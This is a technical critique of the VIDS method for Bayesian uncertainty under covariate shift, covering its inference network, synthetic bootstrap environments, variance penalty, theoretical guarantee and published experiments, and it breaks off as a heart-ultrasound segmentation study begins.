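Without the last term, this is Zellner's g-prior with g = 1, which gives the prior as much weight as the whole training set. A common choice in statistics is g = n, which gives the prior the weight of a single observation.

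Under the g-prior, predictions remain uncertain when a feature that varied little in training changes. The term $x^* x^{*\top}$ reduces this uncertainty by lowering the prior variance in the direction of the new input. x* could make the weights less certain only by removing information, for example by making the training labels count less when x* is unlike the training inputs.

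## VIDS: training the inference network on bootstrap samples

Under the VIDS prior, every new input x* has its own posterior over the weights. Fitting a separate approximation for each input would make predictions slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train an inference network, a second neural network that takes in x* and outputs an approximate posterior over the weights. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the network is trained once and reused for all later predictions.

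Training the inference network requires shifted inputs, but users seldom have any in advance. Slavutsky and Blei therefore draw small random samples from the training data and treat each one as if it came from a different population.

### From a new input to a distribution over weights

The first step is to train an ordinary network on the training set and freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers form an embedding g, which turns an input into a short list of numbers. Only the last layer's weights θ receive a distribution. In the network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the embedding has 16 numbers and the last layer has 160 weights, 16 for each of the ten classes.

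The inference network h receives the average embedding of the n training inputs, joined to the embedding of x*. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in the last layer:

$$(\mu, \sigma) = h_\gamma\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i),\; g(x^*)\Big).$$

The outputs of the inference network h define the approximate posterior q(θ; x*), in which each weight in θ has an independent Gaussian. For CIFAR-10, h takes 32 numbers as input and outputs 320. With the layer sizes that Slavutsky and Blei list, h has about 15 million weights, written γ, and only these change from here on.

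In each training step, the algorithm draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight and sets

$$\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The original paper multiplies ε by the covariance, but Fischer and Özkan Elsen use the standard deviation, as is usual. If μ is 1.0, σ is 0.2 and ε is −0.5, then θ is 0.9, and raising σ by 0.1 would lower θ by 0.05. Writing the draw this way, known as the reparametrization trick, shows how θ changes with the network's outputs, so the algorithm can compute a gradient for γ.

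The algorithm then uses this one draw to estimate the ELBO,

$$\mathcal{L}(x^*) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta; x^*)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid x_{1:n},x^*)\big),$$

where the last distribution is the input-conditioned prior. It adds up these estimates over many different x* and adjusts γ slightly to raise the total. To make a prediction after training, one passes x* through the embedding and the inference network, draws several settings of θ from q, and averages their predictions. Fischer and Özkan Elsen use 20 draws.

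Freezing the embedding keeps the computation small, but it limits what the prior can affect. In Slavutsky and Blei's logistic example, the training data leave the weight on a constant feature undetermined. In a deep network, the weights on such a feature are in the first layer, which is frozen, so VIDS cannot treat them as uncertain.

The inference network also receives x* only through the embedding, so VIDS is vulnerable to feature collapse. Unlike SNGP and DUE, it has no constraint to reduce this risk.

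### Small samples in place of shifted data

The idea of sampling artificial populations comes from Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*. They studied systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person, including people not in the training data. In one experiment, the share of people with blond hair rose from 5% in training to 95% in the test. Designers who knew that hair colour would change could reweight the training data, but the method assumes that they do not know.

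Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore drew many small groups of people and trained the network to do about equally well on all of them. Small groups often have an unusual make-up. If two out of six people are blond, for example, one in five of the possible groups of three has a blond majority. In the experiments, each group was a pair of people or, in a test on butterflies, a pair of species. If 10% of people belong to a rare type, both members of a pair belong to it about 1% of the time, so roughly 69 pairs give an even chance of including at least one such pair. The experiments used between 68 and 200 pairs at a time. The best version of the method did significantly better than ordinary training on both faces and butterflies.

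VIDS draws individual cases instead of people or species. A synthetic environment is a pair of samples drawn with replacement from the training data. The first, with n cases, represents the training data, and the second, with m cases, represents shifted test data. The algorithm draws new environments at every step.

In the original experiments, the first sample has between 500 and 5,000 examples (n), while the second has only 20 or 50 (m). For CIFAR-10, n is 5,000, the size of the whole training set. If a rare group makes up 10% of that set, its share of the first sample is typically between 9.6% and 10.4%. The average embedding therefore hardly changes during training, and nearly all the variation in the inference network's input comes from x*.

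Each case in the second sample has a known label, but the printed objective does not use it to check the prediction at x*. The ELBO for x* rewards weights that fit the labels in the first sample and stay close to the prior. The prior is a fixed formula without labels, and the inference network learns only to approximate the posterior that follows from it, although Slavutsky and Blei write that the prior "essentially learns from data how covariate shifts affect predictive performance". Slavutsky and Benjamini's method does use the labels in each small group to measure performance there.

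### The variance penalty

To make the approximation work across all L environments, Slavutsky and Blei add a term for the variance of their scores. If $\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the ELBOs for the test inputs in environment ℓ, the preprint gives the objective as

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} + \tau\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal{L}^{(1)},\dots,\mathcal{L}^{(L)}\big),$$

with τ = 0.001 in every experiment. The algorithm maximizes this objective, so the plus sign rewards differences between environments. Suppose one setting of γ gives two environments scores of −100 each, and another gives them −60 and −141. The second pair has the lower total, −201, but its variance of about 1,640 adds 1.6 and lifts it to −199.4, above the even pair's −200. With a minus sign, it would fall to −202.6.

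The plus sign is probably a misprint. Krueger and colleagues introduced the penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), where training minimizes a loss, so a plus sign is correct. Fischer and Özkan Elsen maximize the average ELBO and subtract the variance, which has the intended effect.

Krueger and colleagues designed the penalty for data from several real sources that differ systematically. In one test, they trained networks on two collections of coloured digits. Green digits belonged to the higher class 80% of the time in one collection and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A network trained without the penalty relied on colour and was 17% accurate on the test data. With the variance penalty, accuracy was 69%, because the penalty discourages relying on colour, which works better on one collection than on the other.

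The benefit did not carry over to stricter tests, which chose each method's settings without using the test source. There, the penalty made almost no difference on coloured digits (52.1% against 52.0% for ordinary training) or on three image collections. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, pointed out that the method lacked a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty that has one. Krueger and colleagues warn that their penalty treats noise in the outcome the same way as a poor fit. If one source is noisier than the others, the penalty can push the network towards equally bad predictions on all of them.

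In VIDS, the environments all come from one dataset and differ only by chance. If we hold the first sample fixed, the score of an environment is a sum over m independently drawn test inputs, and the expected variance of such sums is m times the variance between single inputs. On average, the penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty on differences between individual inputs, whatever shift a particular sample resembles. Redrawing the first sample adds variance, but this comes from chance differences between samples of hundreds or thousands of cases.

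The penalty gives inputs with low scores only slightly more influence on training. Suppose 10% of the inputs are rare, and their ELBO is 100 lower than that of the common ones. With ten environments, τ = 0.001 and the minus sign, the penalty raises the rare inputs' share of the influence from 10% to 10.2%. In Fischer and Özkan Elsen's version, which averages the scores instead of adding them, the share would be 11.8%.

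The penalty is also difficult to compute because the prior has a normalizing constant, an integral over all possible weights, that depends on x* but not on γ. The constant does not affect the gradient of the sum of the ELBOs, so one can ignore it when maximizing that sum. But it does affect the variance between environments, so omitting it from the penalty would change which environments the penalty favours. Slavutsky and Blei do not explain how they handle this.

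### How many samples a large shift would need

Slavutsky and Blei justify the environments with a theorem, Proposition 3.1. It divides the possible inputs into k bins. Let p be the shares of the training inputs in these bins, and p* the shares of the future test inputs. The theorem assumes that every bin containing test inputs also contains training inputs. Then for any tolerance ε and any failure probability α, there are numbers m and L such that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least one of L random samples of size m has bin shares $\hat p$ with

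$$\lVert \hat p - p^* \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\hat p_i - p^*_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The proof begins by choosing shares that a sample of size m can have exactly. It takes m to be at least 2(k − 1)/ε, rounds the test shares in the first k − 1 bins down to multiples of 1/m, and gives the remainder to the last bin. The rounded shares, q, are then within ε of p*. A standard result from information theory, the method of types, gives a lower bound on the chance that a random sample has exactly these shares:

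$$\xi = \frac{1}{(m+1)^k}\,e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The chance that all L samples miss is at most $(1-\xi)^L$, which is below α if

$$L \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\xi)} \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This number grows exponentially with the sample size and with the divergence between the two populations. Slavutsky and Blei give its order in terms of the tolerance $\epsilon$ as $(1/\epsilon)^k e^{1/\epsilon}\log(1/\alpha)$, which is finite but can be very large.

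Their own CIFAR-10 experiments provide an example. In the training set, 90% of the photographs are clean and 10% are corrupted, while in the test set the shares are reversed. With two bins and samples of 20, an exact match needs 2 clean and 18 corrupted photographs. The probability of drawing one is

$$\binom{20}{2}(0.9)^2(0.1)^{18} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-16}.$$

We would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ bootstrap samples to be 95% sure of getting at least one such sample. The general bound, which is looser, gives about 2 × 10¹⁸. Even if we also accepted samples with 17 or 19 corrupted photographs, which are within a tolerance of 0.1, we would still need about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

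The published experiments use 10 to 30 environments per step. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses 10 in each of 25 steps, or 250 samples. On average, 10% of the 20 photographs in a sample are corrupted, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Of the 250 samples, the one with the most corrupted photographs would usually have six or seven. Corrupted photographs are the majority in about one sample in 1.4 million.

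Smaller samples would vary more, as Slavutsky and Benjamini's pairs did. But VIDS may not need a sample with the right proportions, because it computes a separate posterior for each x*. About 500 of the 5,000 test inputs in the 250 samples are corrupted photographs, and the inference network can learn from each of these separately. It would receive about as many corrupted photographs if the algorithm drew single inputs from the training data without forming environments. The theorem therefore does little to explain any success VIDS has on this kind of shift.

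The theorem also guarantees little when there are many bins. With k bins and samples of 20, the smallest tolerance the proof can guarantee is (k − 1)/10. With 21 or more bins, this is at least 2, which is already the largest possible distance between two sets of shares, so the guarantee adds no information. Splitting each of ten features into a high and a low half gives 1,024 bins, for which a tolerance of 0.1 would require samples of 20,460 cases.

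When there are few bins, each is wide, so a sample can have the same proportion of data in each bin as the test data but still differ greatly within the bins. For example, a bin for corrupted photographs could contain slightly blurred ones in training and heavily blurred ones in the test.

The condition on the bins matters most for new kinds of input. Resampling can change how often a kind of case appears, but it cannot add kinds that the training data lack. If no training molecule contains a certain fragment, no synthetic environment will either. When a share s of the test inputs falls in bins that are empty in training, every sample is at least 2s away from the test distribution, no matter how many are drawn.

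Slavutsky and Blei extend the theorem to some of these cases by discarding the empty bins and rescaling the rest. But their extension assumes that the distance between the training and test shares is already below the tolerance. The original training set would then be an acceptable match, so no resampling would be necessary.

### The weight of the prior

In the ELBO as printed, the divergence from the prior has a weight of 1. In the experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the divergence by λ, which is 0.001 for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for photographs of celebrities and for the synthetic data, and 0.01 for the regression datasets. The effect of λ depends on how the code computes the likelihood.

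If the code adds up the log-likelihoods of the n labels, as the formula does, then maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

gives the same result as keeping the full divergence and counting each label 1/λ times. With λ = 0.005, each label counts 200 times. This is an extreme version of the "cold" posteriors that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

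Many programs average the log-likelihoods over the cases instead of adding them. Each label then has weight 1/(nλ). This weight is 0.4 with n = 500 and λ = 0.005, and 0.1 or 0.2 in the other experiments, so the posterior would be less certain than Bayes' rule implies.

The one-weight model shows how much this matters. The table uses the VIDS prior with its average taken over a range of outcomes centred on zero. The variances exclude the noise in the outcome.

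| Each label counts | x* = 1: mean | x* = 1: variance | x* = 10: mean | x* = 10: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 2.1 | 0.0002 | 20.3 | 0.02 |
| Once | 1.0 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 times | 0.6 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If each label counts 200 times, the new input has almost no effect on the slope at x* = 10. The prediction is close to 20, the ordinary posterior's prediction under a fixed N(0, 1) prior, but the variance is 0.02 instead of 4. With so little uncertainty about the weights, VIDS behaves much like a single trained network. If each label counts 0.4 times, the prior dominates and pulls even the prediction at x* = 1 well below the training data.

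Only the code can show which version produced the published results. Slavutsky and Blei attached theirs to their conference submission and promised a public link on acceptance, but the preprint does not contain one. Fischer and Özkan Elsen promise to release theirs when a journal accepts the paper. Their description of the likelihood is inconsistent. Their equation sums over the pixels in each image and averages over the images, while their text describes averaging over pixels and summing over images. They use λ = 0.1, so with 32 images per environment, the equation would count every pixel 0.3 times. The version in the text would count each image as much as ten labelled pixels, which gives an image of several thousand pixels far less weight than the equation does.

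How Slavutsky and Blei chose λ may also matter. They picked the setting with the highest accuracy or the lowest RMSE, neither of which depends directly on the stated uncertainty. A strong prior pulls predictions towards equal class probabilities or the middle of the range, so selecting for accuracy may well favour a low weight. But λ also controls how wide the posterior is, and they did not check during the search whether that width was right.

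### Whether the inference network can extrapolate

For an unfamiliar x*, the VIDS posterior comes from a neural network that was never trained on such inputs. VIDS was meant to give more uncertain predictions where neural networks are unreliable, but it relies on a neural network to determine how uncertain those predictions should be.

In the one-weight model with the full weight on the prior, the correct posterior for the slope has mean 50/(48 + x*²) and variance 1/(48 + x*²). All the training inputs are 1 or −1, so every synthetic test input is also 1 or −1, and the correct output is always a mean of 1.02 and a variance of 0.020. An inference network that outputs these two numbers for every x* therefore reaches the highest possible ELBO in every environment. At x* = 10, it predicts a mean of 10.2 and a variance of 2.0, while the VIDS prior implies a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 0.68.

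This network has in effect learned a fixed posterior, but its predictive variance still rises with distance, as it does under a fixed prior. An increase in uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore does not by itself prove that the input-conditioned prior caused it.

Other inference networks that fit the training inputs equally well could give almost any answer at x* = 10. ReLU networks eventually become linear in any direction away from the data. Fischer and Özkan Elsen's network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation σ, so when its output changes linearly, σ grows or shrinks exponentially. A trend of 0.1 per unit of distance multiplies σ by 7.4 over 20 units, while a trend of −0.1 divides it by 7.4 and makes the model more certain.

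Research on amortized inference has mostly studied a different source of error, the amortization gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) compares using an inference network with fitting a separate approximation to each case. The network can never do better than the separate fits, and the gap is how much worse it does. The network closes the gap only if it outputs the best approximation for every case in the data.

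A network cannot close the gap if two cases have the same input but need different outputs. Margossian and Blei prove that, in general, a network can close it only for a class of models in which each case has its own hidden variable and all cases share the remaining parameters. In an experiment with 10,000 pictures of clothing, a network with hidden layers of 64 units closed the gap.

VIDS passes this first test for a given training set, because the best Gaussian for θ then depends only on the embedding of x*. It would fail if it had to handle very different training sets. For example, inputs at 1 and −1 have the same average as inputs at 5 and −5, but the second set determines the slope far more precisely. Fischer and Özkan Elsen also give their inference network the standard deviation of the training embeddings, which distinguishes these two sets. Neither version gives the network the training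 labels.

But closing the gap on the training inputs does not ensure good results on new ones. Margossian and Blei list accuracy on held-out data as an open question. An earlier paper, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), argues that an inference network with too much capacity generalizes worse, and that restricting it can help. The paper discusses new cases in general, not only shifted ones, but its argument is a reason for concern about a network that uses 15 million weights to process 32 numbers.

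The later paper *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) studies networks that infer the parameters of a scientific simulator from its output. It divides the error on real data into one part that depends on how densely the training simulations cover similar data, and another that arises when the data are unlike anything the simulator can produce. It bounds only the first part. For VIDS, the error on a photograph with a familiar corruption belongs to the first part, and the error on a molecule with a new fragment may belong to the second.

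One reply is that users can test an amortized method with little computation. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) calls this the most important advantage of amortization, because a trained network can process many synthetic cases with known answers. For VIDS, one could leave a whole group, such as all the corrupted photographs, out of training and then check the uncertainty on that group. This would be a harder test than random resampling, though it would cover only the kinds of shift that someone thought to leave out.

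A stronger test would compare the network's output with a direct computation of the posterior. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) does this for problems with more dimensions or more observations than in training. It measures errors in the posterior mean and covariance, and includes a long sampling run and a separate variational fit for each problem. The original VIDS experiments have at most a few hundred uncertain weights, so the same comparison should be feasible there.

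Another possibility is to build part of the answer into the network. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) does this for datasets larger than those used in training, comparing networks that must learn how the posterior depends on the sample size with networks that have some of this dependence built in. In the one-weight model, an inference network with a variance of the form 1/(a + x*²) would only have to learn a, and the training inputs at 1 and −1 would be enough to determine it. Nobody knows the corresponding formula for a deep network, but the formula for a linear last layer may be a useful starting point.

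Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, prove that amortized methods can also be robust to outliers, such as readings from a faulty instrument. But they aim to stop an outlier from distorting the estimated parameters, whereas VIDS should change its distribution over the weights when x* is unusual.

The most direct remedy is to use the inference network only as a starting point. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of separate fitting after training the network and checking whether the ELBO improves. A clear improvement suggests that the network's answer was not the best available, and further steps can refine it. VIDS could do this for every new input, because the ELBO at x* does not require its label. In the one-weight model, the constant network's ELBO at x* = 10 is about 35 below the maximum, so even a short refit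 would reveal the error. Each prediction would take longer, but with a frozen embedding only the last layer would need refitting. The refit would also show how much of the uncertainty at x* comes from the prior and how much from the inference network's extrapolation, which neither VIDS paper reports.

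## VIDS: the published experiments

Slavutsky and Blei tested VIDS on two simulated problems, six image-classification tasks and three regression datasets. They compared it with SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers, using the same prediction network for all four methods in each experiment. They chose these three methods for comparison because distance-aware methods are also designed to handle covariate shift, but depend on a distance measure fixed in advance.

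The researchers did not tune any method on the final test data, because a user would not know the shift beforehand. They searched for the settings with the best accuracy or RMSE on 50 synthetic test samples of ten cases each. For the image tasks, they ran this search on one corruption and one pair of facial attributes, which they left out of the results.

### Two simulated problems

In the first simulation, y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of x/10. The 500 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the 500 test inputs between 0 and 1, so about half of the test inputs are larger than any training input. (The paper writes the noise as N(0, x/10), which usually means a variance of x/10. Noise of that size would by itself produce an RMSE of 0.22 on the test outcomes, far above most of the reported scores.)

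The second simulation is a two-class problem in which the probability that y = 1 is

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10x-5)}}.$$

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends. The training data leave out every input between 0.3 and 0.7, while about 26% of the test inputs fall in this gap. Both simulations use a network with one hidden layer of eight units. The number in brackets beside each average is the spread that Slavutsky and Blei report.

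| Method | Regression: RMSE | Classification: accuracy | Classification: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 (0.002) | 0.900 (0.009) | 0.011 (0.003) |
| Density uncertainty layers | 0.081 (0.010) | 0.900 (0.008) | 0.018 (0.000) |
| DUE | 0.110 (0.008) | 0.880 (0.001) | 0.034 (0.007) |
| SNGP | 0.488 (0.004) | 0.844 (0.027) | 0.099 (0.038) |

In the regression, the noise alone gives an RMSE of 0.058, so VIDS comes close to the best possible score. An ordinary straight-line fit would come closer still, though the networks were given no information that the relation was linear. SNGP is a weak baseline here, because its score is worse than the 0.39 from predicting the average training outcome, 0.25, for every test case. Slavutsky and Blei attribute SNGP's poor score to overfitting.

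RMSE does not measure uncertainty, so the claim that only VIDS has the correct variance pattern rests on plots. In these plots, VIDS's range widens steadily with x, DUE's is too narrow at high x, and the other two methods' ranges are too wide. But two simpler mechanisms also produce a steadily widening range. A network that estimates the noise could learn the trend below 0.5 and continue it, and an uncertain slope produces the same widening under a fixed prior, as in the one-weight model. Slavutsky and Blei also changed the upper limit of the training inputs to 0.25 and 0.75, which changes the size of the shift but does not distinguish between these explanations.

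The classification problem is the only one with a reported calibration error. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be right about 90.6% of the time, so VIDS and density uncertainty layers are both close to the best possible accuracy. Their calibration errors differ by less than one percentage point, and both are surprisingly small. With 500 test cases in ten equal bins, even the forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have an average calibration error of about 0.025, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. The reported errors may be this small because the calculation used fewer bins or compared the forecasts with the true probabilities, which are known in a simulation.

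Slavutsky and Blei report that VIDS is more uncertain in the unseen middle than at the edges, as it should be, while DUE and density uncertainty layers raise their variance at the edges. This is a success for the forecasts but weak evidence for the prior, because the logistic curve creates the same shape on its own. A small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.0066 at either end. Equal uncertainty about the logit everywhere would therefore give 38 times as much uncertainty about the probability in the middle as at either end.

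The design also suits the VIDS prior particularly well. The prior's x* term favours weights that predict probabilities near 50% for the new input, and the inputs missing from training are those whose true label probabilities are near 50%. A harder test would train on the middle and predict at the edges, where the correct label is almost certain and a pull towards 50% makes predictions worse.

### Photographs, faces and tables

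Three experiments use photographs from CIFAR-10, each with one type of corruption (defocus blur, glass blur or changed contrast). Of the 5,000 training images, 90% are clean and 10% are corrupted. Of the 5,000 test images, 10% are clean and 90% are corrupted. The network is small, with two convolutional blocks of 32 filters each.

The three experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, simulate selection bias. The training set has 500 images, 90% of which show people with a chosen attribute. In the test set, 90% of people lack it. The attribute is pale skin or grey hair when the networks predict blond hair, and heavy makeup when they predict sex. It is normally visible in the picture, so selecting on it changes $p(x)$ but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ roughly unchanged.

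Slavutsky and Blei used a clustering algorithm to split each regression dataset (Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality) into two clusters by the cases' features. The more spread-out cluster supplied 90% of the training data, and the tighter one supplied 90% of the test data. This direction is easier for a linear model than the reverse, because widely spread inputs determine its slopes more precisely.

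VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest average RMSE on all three regression datasets, over ten repetitions each. If the four methods were equally good and the nine experiments independent, a given method would come first in all nine about once in 260,000 tries. The experiments are not fully independent, but luck is still unlikely to explain all nine results.

The prior may not be the explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, the listed settings give SNGP about 2,000 passes through the training images and DUE about 500, enough for a network to overfit 5,000 pictures. VIDS takes only 25 steps after the embedding has been trained and frozen. The weight on the divergence from the prior also differs. It is never above 0.01 for VIDS, while the corresponding setting is always 1 for SNGP and density uncertainty layers, which suggests that the search did not vary it.

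Accuracy is hard to interpret in the experiment with grey hair. Few people have both grey and blond hair, so nearly all the blond examples must come from the 50 training images of people without grey hair. If one in seven of those people is blond, the network has about seven blond examples. Answering "not blond" every time would then be right for 87% of the test set. As with the drug assays, it would help to compare the other forecasts with the constant forecast.

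For the regression experiments, the main text describes a linear model, but the appendix lists several hidden layers, which may belong to the inference network. If the model was linear, the x* term could lower the RMSE under a shift just by pulling predictions towards the middle of the outcome range. Ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes with an ordinary fixed prior, would have been a natural comparison.

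In these experiments, a tenth of the training data always comes from the shifted group, so none of them tests a wholly new kind of input. In this respect they are easier than the tests of Izmailov and colleagues, whose networks were trained without corrupted images.

### Missing comparisons

The preprint's abstract describes the uncertainty estimates as substantially improved, and the NeurIPS abstract adds that they improve on existing approaches. On real data, however, the preprint reports only accuracy and RMSE, which do not assess uncertainty estimates. Calibration error and negative log-likelihood could have been computed from the predictions the experiments had already produced.

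The preprint also does not test a deep ensemble, although it cites Ovadia and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. That study examined how accuracy and uncertainty change together under shift in image, text and categorical data, and ensembles did best as the shift grew. An ensemble of five would have taken little compute here, since one repetition of an image experiment took less than 18 minutes on a single graphics processor.

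The preprint also does not report how well the ordinary network that VIDS starts from performs. That network may already have been more accurate than the three rivals. The preprint includes no Bayesian network with a fixed prior and no version of VIDS with one part removed, so we can't tell how much of any gain comes from the input-conditioned prior, the synthetic environments, the variance penalty or the short training. The NeurIPS abstract mentions no experiment that would separate these contributions.

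### How far small comparisons can be trusted

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how much such comparisons depend on the particular training sample. They compared six methods (a single MAP network, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, variational inference, a deep ensemble and conformal prediction) on one simulated and four real regression datasets. For each training size from 30 to 500 cases, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and scored the trained models on the same held-out test set.

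The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome; lower scores are better. If a Gaussian prediction misses by 3 units, the CRPS is 2.4 for σ = 1, 1.8 for σ = 3 and 2.7 for σ = 10. Like the negative log-likelihood, the CRPS penalizes ranges that are too narrow or too wide, but it penalizes a single confident mistake less, so it varies less between small samples.

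Zhan and colleagues then modelled the score of method m on training set i as

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2),$$

where $\mu_m$ is the method's long-run average, $\gamma_i$ is the effect of a training set that is easy or hard for every method, and $\sigma_m$ is the remaining variation. From this they computed the probability that one method has a better long-run average than another. The table gives the probability that dropout beats the ensemble.

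| Training cases | Simulated | Energy use of buildings | Concrete strength | Kin8nm | Yacht resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

With 50 training cases, dropout is clearly better on three datasets and clearly worse on the yacht data. On the building data, the order reverses between 100 and 200 cases, so results from a single training size don't establish a general ranking.

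Even a certain ranking may not show up in a single new experiment. With 50 simulated training cases, dropout's average CRPS is lower by 0.015, and the probability that this reflects a true difference rounds to 1. But the two scores also vary from one training set to the next. If the true difference is Δ and the standard deviation of the difference in a new experiment is $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$, the better method comes out ahead with probability

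$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For dropout and the ensemble, this is only 72%. To reach 80%, the difference would have to be 0.021, which Zhan and colleagues call the minimum detectable difference.

The figure of 0.021 implies a $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ of about 0.025. Averaging ten independent experiments divides that by √10, and the better method then leads 97% of the time. The ten repetitions behind the VIDS results therefore help, provided that each one draws new data. In the simulated classification problem, this is doubtful for at least one method. Drawing 500 new test cases should by itself change the accuracy by about 1.3 points between repetitions, but the reported spread for DUE is only 0.1 points. If the repetitions reused the same data, their spread reflects only the randomness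 of training.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the score used. On the simulated data, Zhan and colleagues ranked the six methods by CRPS and again by the interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. With 500 training cases, the typical agreement between the two rankings was 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means about 13 of the 15 pairs of methods were in the same order. A ranking by RMSE or accuracy is an even poorer guide to how well the methods estimate uncertainty because, unlike CRPS and the interval score, these scores don't measure it.

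Both studies use the Concrete dataset, and two results on it are relevant to VIDS. With 100 or more training cases, variational inference with a fixed prior had the best average CRPS, but the VIDS comparison did not include this kind of network. As the number of training cases rose from 50 to 500, the ensemble's CRPS improved from 0.451 to 0.416, but its stated uncertainty became less reliable, with the share of outcomes inside its 90% ranges falling from 49% to 39%.

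The concrete test may also contain an accidental shift. Conformal ranges should contain about 90% of the outcomes if the training and test cases are exchangeable, but with 500 cases they contained only 59%. They contained 90% on Kin8nm, so a programming error is unlikely. Zhan and colleagues treat the difference as variation between datasets, but a more specific explanation is that their fixed test set was not a random sample of the concrete data.

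The study recommends reporting a stable score such as CRPS together with the probability that one method is truly better, checking whether the difference is large enough to detect at the training size used, and repeating the comparison on other datasets where possible. It is limited to regression with fairly small networks, and it does not vary the shift deliberately. Its method can be applied to the VIDS image experiments, but its numerical results can't.

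### Isolating the prior

A direct test would keep one frozen embedding and change only the prior on the last layer. Three versions are enough: a fixed Gaussian prior, the VIDS prior with imaginary labels at the training inputs alone, and the full VIDS prior with imaginary labels at x* as well. The difference between the last two is the effect of the new input. The one-weight model, with the full weight on the prior, shows how large this effect can be at x* = 10.

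| Prior | Mean prediction | Variance, excluding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed N(0, 1) | 20 | 4 |
| Imaginary labels at the training inputs | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Imaginary labels at the training inputs and x* | 3.4 | 0.68 |

The imaginary labels at the training inputs account for more than half of the change between the first and last rows, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the effect of the new input.

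The first stage should omit the inference network. The CIFAR-10 model has only 160 uncertain weights, so one could sample or fit the posterior separately for each of a few hundred test inputs. The second stage would add the inference network and train it on synthetic environments and, separately, on single inputs drawn from the training data, with and without the variance penalty. Under the fixed prior, the correct posterior is the same for every x*, so any change in the network's output between inputs is a measurable error.

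The weight on the prior should be tuned equally thoroughly for each version, using negative log-likelihood on a corruption that does not appear in the final test. The share of corrupted training images should be varied from 10% to 1% to none, because a method meant for unfamiliar inputs should keep its advantage as those inputs become rarer in training. The simulated classification problem should be run both with the middle missing and with the edges missing.

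The results should list familiar and shifted inputs separately, and report the disagreement between sampled weights as well as the final probabilities. If the x* term works as Slavutsky and Blei intend, the full prior should increase disagreement mainly where errors increase. A method that is less confident about everything would also look better under a shift. To rule this out, one can soften the second version's probabilities with a temperature until its average confidence on familiar inputs matches the full prior's, and compare the two on shifted inputs. The same table should include the original network and an ensemble of five.

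Smaller differences take more repetitions to detect. With the variation that Zhan and colleagues found at 50 training cases, eight independent repetitions would put the better method ahead 95% of the time if the true difference in CRPS were 0.015. If the difference were 0.005, 68 repetitions would be needed.

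## Heart ultrasound: adult-trained segmentation tested on infants

Fischer and Özkan Elsen trained VIDS-Seg only on ultrasound images of adults' hearts, tested it on children's, and measured how well its uncertainty matched its errors. The original VIDS experiments, by contrast, always had some shifted cases in the training data, and on real data they reported only accuracy and RMSE.

### Outlining the left ventricle

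The left ventricle pumps blood from the heart to the body. Doctors judge its strength by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}.$$

If an infant's ventricle holds 10 millilitres when full and 4 when contracted, the ejection fraction is 60%. A specialist estimates these volumes by tracing the edge of the ventricle in one video frame where it is full and one where it is contracted. A segmentation network traces the edge by classifying every pixel as inside or outside the ventricle.

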